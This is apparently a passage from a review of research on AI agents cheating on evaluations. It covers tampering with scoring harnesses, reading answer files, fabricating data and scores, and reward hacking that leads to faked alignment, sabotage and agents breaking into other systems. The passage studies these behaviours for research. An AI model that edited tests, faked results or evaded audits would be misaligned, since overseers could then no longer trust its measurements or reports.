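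The counts include every edited test as a case of cheating, even when the edit corrected a mistake. In one example, the benchmark had deliberately made a line in a test false, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed it. The agent disobeyed its instructions, but the line was then correct. Similarly, a caretaker might recalibrate a thermometer that read two degrees too high after the owners had told him not to touch it. Everitt and colleagues' definition could still count this as tampering, because he broke a condition the owners relied on, but the readings would be more accurate. A count of altered tests therefore overstates how often agents corrupt a measurement.

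### Agents that rewrite their own scoring code

A *self-improving agent* repeatedly rewrites its own *harness*, the program that runs a language model, gives it tools and tracks its results. The system scores each version and builds on those that do well. A single rewrite can therefore both improve the agent and change how its score is produced. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) extends Roger and colleagues' idea of measurement tampering to this whole cycle. In the paper's opening example, most of a rewrite is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it.

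Wang and colleagues label each finding on two axes. The first is the job that the altered code does, which can be running a version of the agent (*execution*), scoring it (*evaluation*), choosing what to keep (*selection*), storing results (*recording*) or handing material to later versions (*propagation*). The second is the obligation that the edit breaks:

- *measurement validity*: a measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it;
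- *representational fidelity*: a record matches what happened;
- *procedural integrity*: an edit follows the procedure that governs a computation or decision;
- *access boundaries*: an action stays within what the system permits;
- *protected artifacts*: protected files and data remain as they should be;
- *provenance*: each result carries the right source and version;
- *completeness*: nothing required is missing.

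Failures of measurement validity and representational fidelity are close to Campbell's two ways of corrupting an indicator. In the first, the figure is true but no longer informative, and in the second, it is false. Suppose a version of an agent solves 60% of all its tasks. If the harness scores it only on the easy tasks, gets 90% and records 90%, measurement validity is broken. If the harness scores it on every task, gets 60% and records 90%, representational fidelity is broken. Both edits alter the measurement channel, so the audit distinguishes between kinds of tampering and doesn't compare tampering with gaming. It also counts an edit regardless of what the model intended or whether the score went up.

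Wang and colleagues then used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to examine the published records of five systems. Four of the systems rewrite their own harnesses or workflows. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated researcher that changes only its workspace and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Where findings concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
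| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

Procedural integrity accounted for half of the findings in HyperAgents and 41% in ADAS. Provenance was the most common problem in AFlow, at 48%. False records were prominent only in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 27% of findings concerned representational fidelity and 22% concerned completeness. Measurement validity, the obligation most closely related to Goodhart's law, wasn't the main problem in any of the four systems.

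These figures depend on the auditor's accuracy. To test it, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits in real rewrites. Each pair had one tampering edit and one harmless edit, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. When Luna had to find the tampering on its own, it caught 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It named the right obligation for 46.0% of the tampering edits, counting those it missed as errors, so it was right about roughly 61% of those it found. For the code's job, the figure was 40.2%. GPT 5.6 Sol, a larger model, found 86.7% and named the obligation correctly for 61.3%, but it cost about 30 times as much and raised more false alarms.

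A false-alarm rate of 6.3% per edit can add up. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits, and Luna flagged each with that probability independently, it would report at least one false finding 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the ones Wang and colleagues matched to tampering, and Luna also misses some tampering, which makes the reported rates too low. So it seems safe to conclude that harness tampering is common in some of these systems, but not that ADAS is worse than HyperAgents. The breakdown by obligation is even less reliable, because Luna gets so many labels wrong and some of the counts are small. AFlow's 48%, for example, is about ten findings out of 21.

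The most worrying result is that some agents' edits to their tests survived selection. The final best agents in HyperAgents carried an average of 5.2 findings from their ancestors, and those in the Darwin Gödel Machine carried 3.5. Some of these edits were made in the first ten iterations and lasted for 80 to 100 iterations. A self-improving agent can pass an altered test on to its successors, so the damage may not be limited to one result, as it is with an ordinary agent.

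### Opening the answer file

Much recent cheating is neither tampering nor plain gaming. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories, from mathematical research to chess, and left a clue to a shortcut in most of them. In one assignment, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Opening the file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer does not. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

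In eight of the ten categories, agents cheat mainly by looking at something they shouldn't use, such as an answer key, another candidate's story or a hidden marking scheme. This isn't tampering, because it leaves the measurement channel alone. It isn't plain gaming either, because the submitted work may be just what the task asked for, and only its source is at fault. A client who needs a proof may be happy if an agent finds one in an archive, but an interviewer testing mathematical ability won't be. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, this counts as crossing an access boundary. Among Campbell's cases, it most resembles Texarkana, where pupils knew the test answers in advance.

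The other two categories, board games and sycophancy, differ from these and from each other. In board games, the agent cheats mainly by getting moves from a chess or Go engine. The score for sycophancy, the tenth category, reflects how far a model shifts a probability towards what the user believes or has a financial stake in. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10 on sycophancy and Grok 4.7 scored 11, so the large gap between their totals comes from other categories.

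Nobody can calculate a rate of tampering from these totals, because the rules in six categories also count attempts to manipulate the scoring, but each run or task gets only a single yes or no. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned.

Some of the assignments cannot be completed honestly. The photograph checker accepts only places near a random point unrelated to where the photograph was taken, and a jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces. Phan and colleagues tried to make success look possible because an agent may reasonably try to repair a test that is obviously broken, a problem they raise with *ImpossibleBench*. But their own rates still partly reflect what agents do after honest work has failed repeatedly, and agents may behave better on ordinary jobs.

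Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. Adding "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" cut the average score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 47.4% to 4.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. In a separate chess test, replacing one sentence that had asked agents to beat the best chess programs cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating from 90% to 15%. A difference between the tampering rate in one benchmark and the gaming rate in another could therefore easily come from the instructions. A fair comparison has to let agents either tamper or game in the same task, as *ImpossibleBench* does.

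### Invented data

In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) count cases by type for agents that do machine-learning research. They asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to improve on published results in 48 tasks. The scoring program runs an evaluation function that the agent supplies, so the agent controls part of its measurement channel. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 spent more than four hours trying to get the required model to work. It then generated random data, calculated an error value from it, altered the figures that automated checks relied on, and reported a 59% improvement.

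The audit labelled 45 cheating runs, some of them more than once.

| Label | Runs | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 23 | The score came from invented data |
| Substituted architecture | 15 | The agent replaced the required model with a trivial one |
| Hard-coded metric | 12 | The agent wrote in the score itself |
| Validation gaming | 8 | The agent faked the evidence that checks looked for |
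| Target leakage | 4 | The invented data had the published score built in |

Replacing the model breaks the rules, but the score may still be accurate for the substituted model. The other four labels all involve false data, a false score or false evidence. If every run had at least one label, at most 15 of the 45 runs had only a substituted model, so at least 30 corrupted the measurement. The mix was quite different among the OpenAI models in *ImpossibleBench*, which mostly special-cased when a single test was wrong. One likely reason is that DeltaML-Bench let agents write part of the scoring code, which makes tampering easy.

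The sample warrants caution. Moukpe and colleagues report cheating rates that imply about 140 flagged runs, so the 45 runs here seem to be a subset. Language models did part of the auditing, and nobody estimated how often the audit was wrong. The audit's results also depended heavily on the software around the model. It flagged between 9.4% and 47.9% of runs with one design and none with another, which searched through many possible solutions. Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which design feature caused the difference.

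A pilot study of scientific machine learning suggests what happens when researchers take the scoring away from the agent. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, first gave an agent 12 tasks with the original code and data. It cheated badly on five. They sort the cheating into four types without saying how many cases fell under each:

- reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data;
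- using the test data to choose or tune a model;
- changing the scoring method;
- writing in the final outputs directly.

Changing the scoring method is tampering. Using the test data also involves forbidden access. Selective reporting gives a true figure for the wrong set of examples, which looks like a failure of measurement validity in Wang and colleagues' terms.

For the main study, Ming Zhong and colleagues kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent do the scoring. Another agent looked for cheating and flagged none in any run, across 25 tasks and four agents. Auditors from three model families, which had caught every known case from the pilot, agreed when they rechecked half of the runs. The researchers had also cleaned up the code and data, so securing the channel may not fully explain the result. Still, this is good evidence that securing it prevents several kinds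 of cheating at once.

Locking the channel doesn't ensure that the metric is a good one. On a power-grid task, Claude Opus reduced the official error by 64.4%, partly by adding a version of that error to the model's training loss. This is ordinary engineering, and nothing suggests that it was cheating. But regressional or extremal Goodhart might appear in a system tuned so directly to one number, and neither the lock nor the auditor would detect it.

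### Incidents that nobody planted

Most of these studies deliberately give agents an opportunity to cheat, so they are better evidence of what agents will do with such opportunities than of how often they arise. Incidents from ordinary development are harder to classify. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic rolled back in 2026 because agents had learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to earn a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. The disclaimers look like gaming, but addressing the reviewers might be an attempt to influence the people or programs doing the judging, which would be closer to tampering.

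In another incident, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor. Breaking into another company's systems goes well beyond gaming or tampering with a measurement to raise it, though an agent could break in for either purpose.

Tests before release can miss such behaviour. In a September 2026 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Companies are therefore starting to use planted temptations to check their models. These tests have the same weakness, because a model can pass by declining only the temptations somebody thought of.

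### Does learning to game lead to tampering?

The oldest direct evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on simple tasks that were easy to game, starting with flattery. According to Ziqian Zhong and colleagues' summary in *ImpossibleBench*, the models then cheated in more complex settings too, and sometimes modified both their reward function and the training code. In this experiment, learning to game made some tampering more likely. The experiment didn't test whether learning to tamper would also lead to gaming.

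Anthropic followed this in 2025 with a study that used coding environments from its own production training. MacDiarmid and colleagues used invented documents or prompts to tell a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, pretending to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses and sabotaging safety research in 12% of cases. The study supports the broad claim that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehavior, but it groups all reward hacking together and doesn't separate edited tests from special-cased answers.

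It also found that prompts that changed what cheating meant in context weakened the link between cheating and the wider misbehaviour, although the model cheated as often as before. This bears on the classification because, if it is right, whether one kind of misconduct leads to another depends partly on how training presents it, and two models could learn the same trick with different consequences. The evidence for this is not very firm. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found some of the wider misbehaviour when they ran a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. But when a reader remarked on the low rates and wide error bars, Golechha and colleagues agreed that these made it hard to say much about the effect of the prompts.

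Cheating may also increase without anyone trying to teach it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before and one from after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. The trained model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% increase would raise a cheating rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks.

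Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call all of this specification gaming, but their eight settings mix gaming with tampering. In one, a model writes code to satisfy a test that is wrong. In another, a sales agent reaches its quota by logging sales that don't count, which makes the record false. In a third, a customer-service agent may send the link for rating its work to friendly customers more often than to angry ones, so every rating is honest but the average is too high. The sales and ratings settings are in the non-coding group, while the wrong tests are in the coding group. Because the type of cheating varies with the type of work, we can't conclude from the gap between 301% and 43% that training encourages gaming more than tampering.

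EleutherAI had difficulty training its Qwen 3 models to cheat, which suggests that cheating doesn't always spread. At the other extreme, Phan and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in deliberately vulnerable environments and found that the agents would attack other organisations' systems in simulations to get a higher reward.

None of these studies trains one model to tamper and another to game, then gives each the chance to do both. *ImpossibleBench* suggests a way to do this. Researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks with locked tests, where only special-casing succeeds, and another on tasks with editable tests, where special-casing fails. They would then give both copies new tasks that allow either method. If the copy trained on locked tests edited tests in 30% of these tasks, compared with 5% before its training, learning to game would have led to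 tampering. If it stayed at 5% but special-cased far more often, it would have learned to game without learning to tamper.
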